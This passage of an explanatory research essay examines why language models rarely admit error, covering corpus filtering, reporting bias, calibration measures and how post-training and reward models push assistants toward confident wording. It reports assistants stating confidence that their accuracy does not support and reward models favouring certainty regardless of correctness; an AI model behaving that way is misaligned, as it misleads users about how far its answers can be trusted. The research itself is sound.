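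| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

Blogs, comments and question-and-answer forums make up 32% of the unfiltered text. FineWeb-Edu reduces this share to about 22%, but DCLM raises it to 41%. Quality filters therefore don't always reduce the share of text from informal places where people admit error or doubt. Both filters still discard most informal text, because they discard most text of every kind. Even DCLM cuts comments and discussion forums from about 17 billion tokens to under 4 billion.

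These figures also don't show which comments survive filtering. The examples of good text used to train the DCLM filter are mostly answers, and the Allen Institute trained the Olmo 3 filter on similar examples plus collections of chatbot conversations. Such a filter might keep a reply that clears up a confusion but drop a thread in which several people are confused. It also brings the style of existing assistants into pretraining, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the corpus from those of post-training.

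Presentation strongly affects how filters for educational value score a page. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information and change only the presentation. Average scores rose under all three filters tested, for example from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu. Depending on the filter, 5% to about 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted.

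An encyclopaedic rewrite would normally remove "I" and any account of how the writer formed a belief. It would also fix bad grammar and messy layout, so the experiment can't show which change raised the scores. Grammar and layout may well matter more. When developers inspected the highest- and lowest-scoring pages for *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), the top pages were well structured and full of knowledge, while the bottom ones were poorly written or uninformative. A simpler test would be to delete only the admissions from a set of pages and score them again.

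### Candid text that gets in

Some of the surviving text is very candid. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue with it, and publicly award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. These threads belong with the comment sections and forums in the table, but Wettig and colleagues do not give a separate figure for them.

For other sources, how developers collect the text matters as much as whether it is public. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, and its editors argue about mistakes on talk pages. But Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mix, and the Olmo 3 report lists no separate source for talk pages or edit histories. Code makes up 6.9%. Programmers often undo changes that turn out to be wrong, and these reversals appear in a project's version history but not in a copy of the finished files.

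Academic PDFs make up another 13.6% of the mix. These could include retraction notices and papers with negative results, though the published breakdown does not separate them from other papers. It also has no category for incident reports, in which a company explains what caused an outage and sometimes describes the engineers' wrong first guesses.

Newspapers publish corrections too. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorts 234 of them, from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei between 2020 and 2023, into 11 types of error, such as choosing the wrong character for a word that sounds the same. Corrections like these are public, prompt and sincere, but they usually give only the wrong version and the right one, without the reasoning that led to the mistake.

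### How to count admissions

Nobody appears to have published a direct count of admissions of error in a large pretraining corpus. Researchers have counted related features, such as words that signal doubt, changes of approach in mathematical text, and correction markers in fine-tuning data. *Self-Correction Bench* reports a median of zero correction markers per example in several fine-tuning collections.

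The simplest method would be to search for phrases. *Infini-gram* (2024) made this possible for a trillion tokens, and *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 45.6 terabytes of text. The index used in *Infini-gram mini* works like an alphabetical list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. The places where "I was wrong" begins are therefore next to each other, so the computer can count them without reading the corpus. Counting a short phrase takes less than half a second. The tool can also retrieve the document containing each match.

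A search of web text for "I was wrong" could return a detective's dialogue in a novel, a newspaper's quote from a minister, or a programmer's account of a bug in their own code. It would also return "I was wrongly accused", because it matches characters rather than words. Some matches look like admissions but blame somebody else, such as "I was wrong to trust him".

Which matches to count depends on the question. A model can learn what an admission looks like from all three speakers. But the novelist loses nothing when the detective admits a mistake, and hundreds of newspapers may repeat the minister's one sentence. To learn how readily people admit their own errors in writing, a researcher should count only sincere admissions like the programmer's. The researcher could estimate their number by reading a random sample of matches. If 200 out of 500 were of this kind, the true share would probably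 be within about four percentage points of 40%, and the researcher could multiply the total number of matches by 0.4.

Sampling cannot recover admissions that the search missed. Someone who writes "never mind, I misread the manual" has admitted an error without using the search phrase, and a newspaper correction rarely uses "I" at all. A classifier could catch more of these. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest existing one. The paper defines intellectual humility (recognizing one's own intellectual limits) and its opposite, arrogance. Three people then labelled about 350 Reddit posts.

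The annotators agreed only moderately (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they dropped the categories that appeared in fewer than four posts. A language model given the same definitions labelled about 40% of the humble posts as neutral. Humility is also broader than admitting an error, since someone can acknowledge that they might be wrong without having made an error.

If admissions are rare, false alarms would be a worse problem than missed cases. Suppose that one post in a thousand contains an admission, and that a classifier finds 60% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. In a million posts, it would flag 600 real admissions and 9,990 posts without one, so about 94% of the flagged posts would be false alarms. A researcher would have to check a sample by hand before trusting the total.

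Xu and colleagues' index contains most of what is needed for a rough test of filtering. It covers three crawls from early 2025 and the filtered DCLM corpus, so a researcher could compare how often sincere admissions occur per million English words in each. The comparison would have to allow for the crawls being more recent and containing more duplicates, but a much lower rate in the filtered corpus would still suggest that the filters were responsible.

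### Rare compared with what?

Even a rare phrase can appear many times in a large corpus. A phrase that appears once in every million tokens appears 15 million times in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, so it is very unlikely that large models were trained without any examples of people admitting mistakes.

The claim makes more sense as a relative one, that people admit errors in writing much less often than they make them. Adding more text of the same kind raises the number of admissions but not their frequency, and a model learns the frequency. Filtering can raise or lower it. In one example from the Olmo 3 report, the developers drop the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeat the top 5% seven times, which removes any admissions on the bottom pages and includes those on the top pages seven times.

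In Scheel's comparison of psychology papers, the first hypothesis failed in 4% of ordinary papers and 56% of registered reports. This suggests roughly that failures in the field's ordinary papers may be as much as 14 times too rare. Yet 100,000 ordinary papers would still contain about 4,000 failed predictions, so a model trained on them would have plenty of examples of failure but would badly underestimate how often it happens.

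## How a model learns from a record with gaps

Researchers met this problem well before chatbots existed, when they tried to teach computers common sense from text. Many of their programs counted how often a statement appeared and treated frequent statements as probably true. Gordon and Van Durme questioned that assumption in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "hugged" only 610,000 times. A program that relied on these counts would rate murder as more common than hugging.

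Their explanation is that writers try to be informative and interesting, so they leave out what readers already know, such as that a friend has two legs. This explanation doesn't depend on shame, and the counts show some successes mentioned more often than failures and some failures mentioned more often than successes. "Won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Some of the losers are probably described in phrases like "came fourth". But "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time", because people expect each other to be on time and are more likely to mention lateness. Reporting bias can therefore also make a failure look more common than it is.

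### The arithmetic of a biased record

Gordon and Van Durme give no formula, but the basic relation is simple. The share of an event in text is proportional to how often it happens, multiplied by the chance that somebody reports it. For projects that either fail or succeed,

share of failures in text = f × r_F / (f × r_F + (1 − f) × r_S),

where f is the true failure rate, r_F is the chance that someone reports a failure, and r_S is the chance that someone reports a success.

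In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 projects fail and 400 succeed. If people report 10% of the failures and 50% of the successes, readers see 60 failures and 200 successes, so failures make up 23% of the reports. On an anonymous forum where people report failures and successes at the same rate, failures make up 60% of the reports, which matches the true failure rate.

The same relation is easier to use in the form of odds:

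odds of failure in text = true odds of failure × (r_F / r_S).

In the example, the true odds of failure are 1.5 to 1 and people are one-fifth as likely to report a failure as a success, so the odds in text are 0.3 to 1, or about 23% failures. If people reported half as many projects of both kinds, the share would still be 23%, because only the ratio of the two reporting rates affects it. A reader can't infer the true failure rate from this share alone. It would also be 23% if 75% of projects failed and people were one-tenth as likely to report a failure as a success, or if 23% failed and people reported both equally often.

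Outside figures can show whether a record reflects how often things happen. Gordon and Van Durme compared their phrase counts with American accident statistics for 2006. Planes crashed 83 times that year and motorcycles 101,474 times, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That is about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash, but these figures are rough because the text also covers other years and countries. Scheel's figures for psychology allow a similar estimate. If predictions in ordinary studies fail as often as those in registered reports, a successful prediction is about 30 times as likely as a failed one to be reported in an ordinary paper.

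### One model, several kinds of author

A corpus contains both the tidy reports and the forum. Suppose that 90% of its project reports come from company websites, where failures make up 23%, and 10% come from the forum, where failures make up 60%. Failures then make up about 27% overall. A model that ignored the source would predict 27% everywhere and be wrong in both places. Pretraining favours a model that predicts 23% on a company website and 60% on the forum, and nothing in pretraining trains the model to reconcile the two rates.

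To make such predictions, a model has to infer from the text what kind of person wrote it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an invented encyclopaedia of 10,000 short articles. Some of its authors believed one set of claims, some believed a different set, and some believed both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small language model on the unlabelled articles and found that, partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to the average for authors who believed only the first set of claims, the model wrote claims from that set 89% of the time.

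Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes an earlier experiment with a model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although the model had never seen the star ratings. When the researchers set that unit to a high value, the model wrote favourable reviews, and when they set it to a low value, it wrote unfavourable ones.

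Andreas also gave a version of GPT-3 the start of a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When Pat was a physicist, the model had Pat predict that the two would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect. The model could write a mistaken belief even though it could also produce the right answer.

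A model's stated confidence can also depend on the supposed author. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three assistants to answer as an expert or as a layperson. The assistants stated more confidence when answering as experts, but they were about equally accurate in both roles. Because the researchers named the role, the experiment doesn't show that a model would infer it unprompted.

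### The colour of a banana

Nobody has data on how often people privately doubt themselves, so the best measurements of how reporting bias passes into models concern the colours of objects. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) compared the colours that people say 521 common objects have, the colours those objects are given in text and the colours that language models predict for them.

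Online workers provided the human judgments by rating how often each object comes in each of 11 basic colours. Every batch included spinach, and the researchers rejected anyone who did not rate it as mostly green. The researchers also counted how often colour words come directly before object names in Google's collection of digitised books and in Wikipedia. In the books, "green banana" appeared more than four times as often as "yellow banana". Writers seldom mention a colour that readers will assume. Objects with one usual colour, such as carrots, had a colour word directly before them in 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

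The researchers then had text-only models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are …". On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the models' predictions had an average correlation of about 63 with the text counts but only 40 to 43 with the human ratings. For objects with one usual colour, the best model chose the right colour 43% of the time, while picking the most common colour in the books would have scored 44%. These results are what we would expect if the models had inherited the bias, but nobody changed the text and retrained a model to check.

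*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to shape, material and size, and found the same kind of distortion. In Wikipedia, for instance, the most common colour for a penguin is blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the researchers concluded that the solution lay in the data.

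All of these models were small, however. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the colour test on GPT-3 and on Google's PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion weights. The text counts gave the right colour for 36% of all the objects, and the largest PaLM gave it for 65%. For objects with one usual colour, the largest versions of both models scored above 80%. The correlations for GPT-3 show how the change came about:

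| Approximate number of weights in GPT-3 | Correlation with people | Correlation with text counts |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 25 | 42 |
| 1.3 billion | 37 | 52 |
| 6.7 billion | 47 | 57 |
| 175 billion | 62 | 56 |

As the model grew, it resembled both the text and people more closely. Its resemblance to the text then levelled off, while its resemblance to people kept rising.

Liu and colleagues got these results by putting five solved examples before each question. The largest PaLM got 81% of the single-colour objects right with the examples and 53% without them. Five examples can hardly have taught it the colours of almost 200 objects. They more likely showed it what kind of text to continue, which would mean the model had already learned many of the colours but did not always use them.

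It is unclear how the larger models learned the right colours. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer passages may state an object's usual colour, which a count of neighbouring words would miss. Larger models may also make better use of the word "most", since people write about green bananas but rarely write that most bananas are green. The books Google counted may also differ from the models' training text.

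More recent colour tests use models that also learn from images. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), such models came close to people's choices for bananas and pumpkins, but some chose green for wheat or pink for a ruby. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) uses drawings of 220 objects, partly filled with expected or unexpected colours, to test how much of an apple, for example, has to be red before a model calls it red. Unlike people, the models do not follow their own stated rules for such judgments. Neither test can show what a current model would learn about colour from text alone.

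### Would more text close the gap?

More text of the same kind leaves the ratio of reporting rates unchanged, so a model should only learn the wrong number more precisely.

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found roughly this with photo captions in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. People who caption a photo seldom say which object is on the left, what will happen next or what is missing from the scene. In a collection of two billion captions, only about 0.1% described where things were relative to each other. The researchers tested 32 versions of a model that matches pictures with captions, varying its size and the amount of training data. Increasing either one did not improve the model's understanding of position or of before and after, and helped only very slightly with negation. Captions mention the number of objects more often, and counting did improve, but far too slowly to reach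 human level in practice. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help.

Asking people did help. When the researchers told them to mention what was absent from a picture, the share of captions that did so rose from 2% to 52%. People could easily write this information down but had seen no reason to include it.

Scale helped with colour because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, black looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse, so a model can combine what it has learned about colours with what it has learned about objects. But "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", so examples of one do little to help a model learn the other.

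Text also contains indirect evidence of what it leaves out. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which implies that people normally have two. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" evidently expected it to break. Failed attempts may leave similar traces, as when an elaborate method in a paper makes sense only if the obvious one didn't work.

If a model can represent what kind of person wrote a text, it could represent what that kind of person tends to leave out. A model can also learn that journals mostly print successes much as a human reader would, from the many articles about publication bias in its corpus, including studies like Scheel's.

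Without such outside information, comparing different authors is not enough. In the invented example, failures make up 23% of company reports and 60% of forum posts. This difference could arise because the companies hide their failures, or because the company reports are accurate and people visit the forum mainly when something has gone wrong.

Even if a model learned the true rate, pretraining would not reward it for reproducing that rate in its writing. A model that had learned that 60% of projects fail would still do best to predict failure in 23% of company reports, because companies report failure at that rate. Similarly, a model can answer that most bananas are yellow but still write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana" when it continues a novel. Larger models may therefore become better both at describing the bias in a kind of writing and at reproducing it.

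### Why an ideal expert has no reason to say "I was wrong"

nostalgebraist's argument about overconfident assistants also begins with what a model infers about an author. Suppose a Princeton physics professor writes that the standard way to simulate a certain exotic plasma is the "Neural Pseudospectral Method". (nostalgebraist made up both the field and the method.) A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still conclude that the professor will go on treating the method as standard, and that it probably is standard. A model that draws these conclusions will predict the rest of the document better. Pretraining rewards this throughout, since all of its text comes from outside the model.

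A model predicts each word from the text so far, including the words it has already written. If it has not learned what the standard method is, it may produce a plausible name because some name has to come next. This guess adds no information about physics, but the model has learned to treat names in such documents as information, so it continues as if a professor had supplied the name.

Researchers had already described this mistake in other settings. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls it self-delusion, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains it with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is will always open the right box. A model trained on records that leave out the expert's knowledge learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model then picks a box itself, it predicts a prize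 with certainty, although a blind choice succeeds only half the time. To avoid the mistake, the model would have to stop treating its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

The mistake can also make an agent persist with a wrong choice. In simulations in *Shaking the foundations*, agents had to find the best of several options by trying them. Those that treated their own choices as evidence tended to repeat those choices and often settled on the wrong option. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models. Once a model has written that Maxwell is the author of some work, for example, it treats that claim as evidence for whatever it writes next.

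A base model can make this mistake too, but it may be continuing text by a student or a forum user, who might well take something back. Post-training casts the model as the ideal expert nostalgebraist describes. That expert would never make the mistake or be confused, so nothing in that role would lead the model to write "I was wrong" or report confusion.

Two findings fit this account. Marks and colleagues describe research that compared the Assistant with other characters a model can represent and found it close to helpful human professionals. The scale used to place these characters already existed in the base models, which suggests that post-training picks out a type of character the model learned from the corpus. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) showed that assistants are more confident in an answer presented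 as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. This would happen if an assistant judged an answer partly by who supposedly wrote it, but also if it had simply learned to stand by its own answers.

### Objections, and what reasoning models changed

One reader of nostalgebraist's post asked whether the argument was about good writing in general or about people whose prestige rests on their competence, and saw no reason why the second group in particular would rarely correct themselves. The difference matters for the claim about withheld text because only the version about prestige suggests self-presentation. Good writing in general contains few corrections because authors fix their mistakes before they publish, and they would do so even if they didn't care about looking clever.

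The argument barely depends on people withholding anything. Even if every expert in the corpus promptly admitted every error, experts would still be right more often than other people, and an ideal expert would always be right. An assistant's reluctance to retract could therefore come from being cast as infallible. Candid experts in the corpus might still make a difference, because post-training can only approximate an ideal expert, and a model learns how experts behave from the ones it has read.

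Another reader objected that the physics professor might be promoting a method of their own. nostalgebraist accepted this as a flaw in the example but not in the argument. Still, if experts in the corpus often exaggerate the importance of their own work, a good predictor will learn to discount such claims, so an expert's word won't always count as strong evidence.

A third reader listed methods for training models to express confidence more accurately and expected the problem to shrink. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's argument, which covers the case where post-training gives no clear signal against overconfidence.

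The most interesting objection came from a reader who had looked at what OpenAI's o1 wrote. o1 was an early reasoning model, a kind of model that writes out its working before it answers. In one passage, it began a sentence that should have ended with the degree of a mathematical expression, but it had not yet worked out the degree. It broke off and wrote "Let me compute the degree". A model imitating a finished proof would probably have filled in a number.

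Reasoning models differ from nostalgebraist's picture in three ways. Their working can produce real information, because a model that calculates step by step may reach a result it could not have given at once. nostalgebraist acknowledged this exception in a footnote. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also favors working that catches mistakes, because such working is more likely to lead to a correct answer and a reward. Finally, the implied author is now someone in the middle of a problem, who might easily write "wait", rather than someone presenting a finished proof.

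These habits may not carry over to the answer. Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat the working as the Assistant's own thoughts or only as a calculation that helps produce the Assistant's behaviour. If they treat it only as a calculation, a model could revise its working freely and still answer as an infallible expert would.

But assistants sometimes retract an answer without prompting. Marks and colleagues report that when someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it agreed in its working, then answered that this was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised. They suspect the cause is a strong bias towards answering "no" to such simple questions. The case is strange, but it shows that a model cast as an expert can still retract an answer.

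### From colour to character

The colour studies make it plausible that a model can pick up a distortion from text and that a larger one can partly overcome it. It is less clear that the same would happen with admissions of error. People leave out the colour of a banana because everyone knows it, and for the same reason they write many other sentences that take it for granted. A private doubt may be known only to the writer, and someone who wants to hide it will also try to remove any hints, so a model would have less indirect evidence.

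Colour words are also easy to apply. A model that has learned "yellow" from lemons and taxis can use it for bananas. The phrase "I was wrong" is just as easy to learn, and a large corpus contains plenty of examples, but it is difficult to know when to use it. That depends on whether a particular step in a particular answer is mistaken, which a model can't determine from how often people write the phrase.

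In the colour studies, the human ratings also serve as the correct answers for judging a model. Human data can't provide a correct rate for how often an assistant should say it was wrong, because that depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. If it gets 5% of its answers wrong, it should ideally retract those answers and no others, however often people fail at the same task. From a complete record of human failures, a model would learn how often people go wrong. If it then applied that rate to itself, it might start apologising for correct answers.

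## Calibration and the expression of doubt

A model can have a realistic estimate of its chances of being right and still sound certain. Suppose someone asks a well-trained base model for the birthday of a person who never appears in its training data. The model spreads its probability over the whole year, which gives each date about 0.3%. But to answer, it has to write one date, so it produces a sentence like "She was born on 7 March", which doesn't show how low the probability was.

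An overconfident model may therefore be computing probabilities that are too high, or computing reasonable ones and choosing words that convey too much certainty. If people leave their doubts out of what they publish, overconfident wording is the more obvious result, since a model trained on few examples of "I'm not sure" will rarely write it. The missing doubts would make the probabilities too high only if they also prevented the model from learning how reliable its answers are.

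### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three bins:

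| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points | 8 points |
| 75% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 5 points | 2 points |
| 55% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0 points | 0 points |

The ECE is 10 percentage points, or 0.10, and a perfect score is zero. This model is overconfident, mainly because ten of its forty highest-confidence answers were wrong. The ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction, so an underconfident model could get the same score.

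A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. The model in the example got 69 answers right. If it gave every answer 69% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which answers to check. Some researchers therefore also measure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.5 on average.

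### What base models learn about their own uncertainty

In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found that base models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. Confidence is easy to measure on these questions because the answer is a single letter and the model computes a probability for each letter.

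Calibration is harder to measure on ordinary questions, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore had a model answer each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

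The explanation Nakkiran and colleagues propose starts from the training loss. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favourite answer to a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If there are only two possible answers, its average loss is

−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673. Pretraining should find easy improvements like this one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They also conjecture, with some support, that pretraining finds these adjustments as long as the model can tell from the question alone which answers it is likely to give.

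A model can learn to track its own uncertainty from web text that contains no expressions of doubt. The text only has to contain enough right answers, because misplaced confidence raises the loss whenever the real text differs from what the model predicted. This is a serious objection to the view that web text leaves models unable to track their uncertainty.

The objection is weaker where the text itself is misleading. Web text usually gives the right answers to trivia questions and school mathematics problems. But in the earlier example of company reports, a base model could be perfectly calibrated about the text by predicting failure 23% of the time, even though 60% of projects fail. If it then told a user that a project had a 23% risk of failure, it would be badly overconfident, and none of these tests would detect the error.

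Base models can also be underconfident, as measured by how often their answers agree. When they reasoned step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common of the 50 answers to a problem was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. To find out whether the chat format was to blame, they tested the post-trained versions both with and without it. The ECE, which here covers the probabilities of all four options, was as follows:

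| Model (billions of weights) | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy improved from 68% to 73%. Most of the increase in error appeared even without the chat format. The error rose less in the larger model of each family, so the effect may be smaller in the leading models, which are much larger than these.

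The stages of post-training differ in how much they harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much worse. This fits their theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, and preference training does not.

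*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a closer comparison between copies of a small Qwen model trained on the same tasks by different methods. The ECE was 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning apparently reversed some of the miscalibration from that earlier training.

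Fine-tuning does not reliably improve calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared calibration after the first and last passes through the fine-tuning data and found that it had worsened in 110 of 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure.

The choice of training examples may affect how well a model judges difficulty. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) trained a Qwen model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions to mathematics problems, using only solutions with the right final answer. This left out failures, much as a journal does when it rejects negative results. Before the training, the Qwen model could judge a problem's difficulty slightly better than chance without first working on it, with an average AUROC of 0.594. Afterwards, the average was 0.526. The researchers did not train another copy on an unfiltered set for comparison, so the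 drop might be due to the missing failures or to the length or style of the solutions.

Some of the calibration lost in post-training can be recovered. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of the assistant made from it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration deteriorates because developers optimise for accuracy and seldom measure anything else.

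### Asking a model how sure it is

The results change when models have to state their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of the four options as the proposed answer and measured its confidence in three ways. They asked whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability the model gave to "true", had the model write a percentage, and had it choose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

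The base models had an average ECE of 0.10 with the first method, 0.39 with written percentages and 0.34 with the verbal scale. So even before post-training, the confidence the models expressed didn't reflect all the information they had about their answers. Post-trained models using the chat format had larger errors, at 0.29, 0.61 and 0.50 respectively.

This is better evidence for an effect of the corpus than the computed probabilities are, since people rarely write a percentage after an answer and a base model has few good examples to learn from. But the test was severe, because three of every four answers shown to the models were wrong. A model that wrote "64%" every time would have an ECE of 0.39. Base models are also bad at following requests, so a poor response to an unfamiliar question may have little to do with how people express doubt.

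Results also vary with how confidence is measured. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes 2023 research in which reinforcement learning from human ratings made models' computed probabilities worse calibrated but their stated percentages better calibrated.

### Hedges on the web

Ulmer and colleagues also looked for a direct link between the doubt in web text and the doubt in models' answers. They counted epistemic markers in 10,000 news articles, 1,000 scientific papers, 500 books from Project Gutenberg and 50,000 Reddit comments. These markers are words and phrases that signal either certainty (strengtheners, such as "undoubtedly") or doubt (weakeners, such as "perhaps"). The researchers took their list of markers from earlier studies, extended it using chatbots and had a linguist check it.

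The most common markers differed between kinds of text, as did the percentages people mentioned. The figure 100% was exceptionally common in news articles, where quoted people often use it to express complete certainty. The figure 50% was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. In the books, 79% of the whole-number percentages never appeared. A model that learns which number to write from text like this will favour a few round numbers, whatever its real chance of being right.

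The researchers then examined 10,000 examples from each of four supervised fine-tuning datasets. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. In every dataset except Aya, however, most markers were neutral or ambiguous.

These counts are rough because many of the words have other uses. The list of strengtheners includes "will", "must" and "should", so "you should save the file first" would count as an expression of certainty. Such sentences are common in instructions. The list of weakeners includes "may", and the search ignored capitalization, so it would presumably count the month as well.

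To compare the text with models, Ulmer and colleagues put 100 questions from each of several subject areas to commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They measured the similarity with Kendall's tau. For markers, this is the share of pairs that have the same order of frequency in the corpus and in the models' answers, minus the share that have the opposite order. It was between 0.33 and 0.53, depending on the corpus, so the rankings agreed on roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of pairs. For percentages, tau was between 0.06 and 0.47.

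We would expect a correlation like this if models copied their expressions of doubt from text. But Ulmer and colleagues caution that they do not know whether these collections were part of the models' training data. A bigger problem is that almost any two samples of English would show some correlation, because both would use "will" far more often than "incontrovertibly". The tau between pairs of human-written collections would be a useful baseline. The correlation also does not show whether models use the markers in the right places.

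In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers asked the models to answer 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee answering a boss or a citizen answering a monarch. The instructions let the models express confidence in words, as a percentage or not at all. In a neutral setting, most used only words, used only numbers or did not state their confidence. When answering a monarch, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

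Calibration varied greatly between roles, even on the same questions. In some roles, expressions of certainty accompanied right answers and expressions of doubt accompanied wrong ones, while in others the pattern was reversed. The models had apparently learned that doubt depends on social position as well as knowledge. People hedge more when they speak to superiors, partly out of politeness. Published doubt is therefore an unreliable guide to how likely people think they are to be wrong, so adding more of it to a corpus would not necessarily teach a model when to hedge.

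### Raters who mark down doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families to answer exam questions and express their certainty. The base models and a GPT-3 model with supervised fine-tuning used more expressions of doubt than of certainty. In versions trained on human preferences, expressions of certainty were more common. This is evidence against the idea that assistants sound certain because hedges are scarce in web text, since base models would then sound certain too.

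To find out why, the researchers tested a reward model, a program trained on human ratings to score answers during reinforcement learning. They had it score answers to questions about capital cities that opened in different ways. The average scores were 4.03 for plain statements such as "It's Nouakchott", 0.82 for responses with strengtheners and −1.86 for responses with weakeners. A model trained to maximize these scores would learn to leave out both kinds of marker, especially expressions of doubt.

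The human ratings behind the reward model showed a much weaker preference. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters slightly preferred plain statements to those with either weakeners or strengtheners. They may have been right to reject hedged answers if those answers were more often wrong. This would not justify the reward model's preference, because it penalised the opening words themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite later research by Leng and colleagues in which reward models favoured confident responses whether or not they were correct.

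Zhou and colleagues also measured how nine assistants from 2023 expressed certainty and doubt, using 284 questions and 49 wordings of a request to express their certainty. Without such a request, only about 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong. Hedged answers were wrong more often, at 68%, so the hedges still carried some information.

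The lack of markers matters because readers take a plain statement as a sign of confidence. In one experiment, 25 people saw only the opening of an answer to a difficult geography question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

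### Tests that reward a guess

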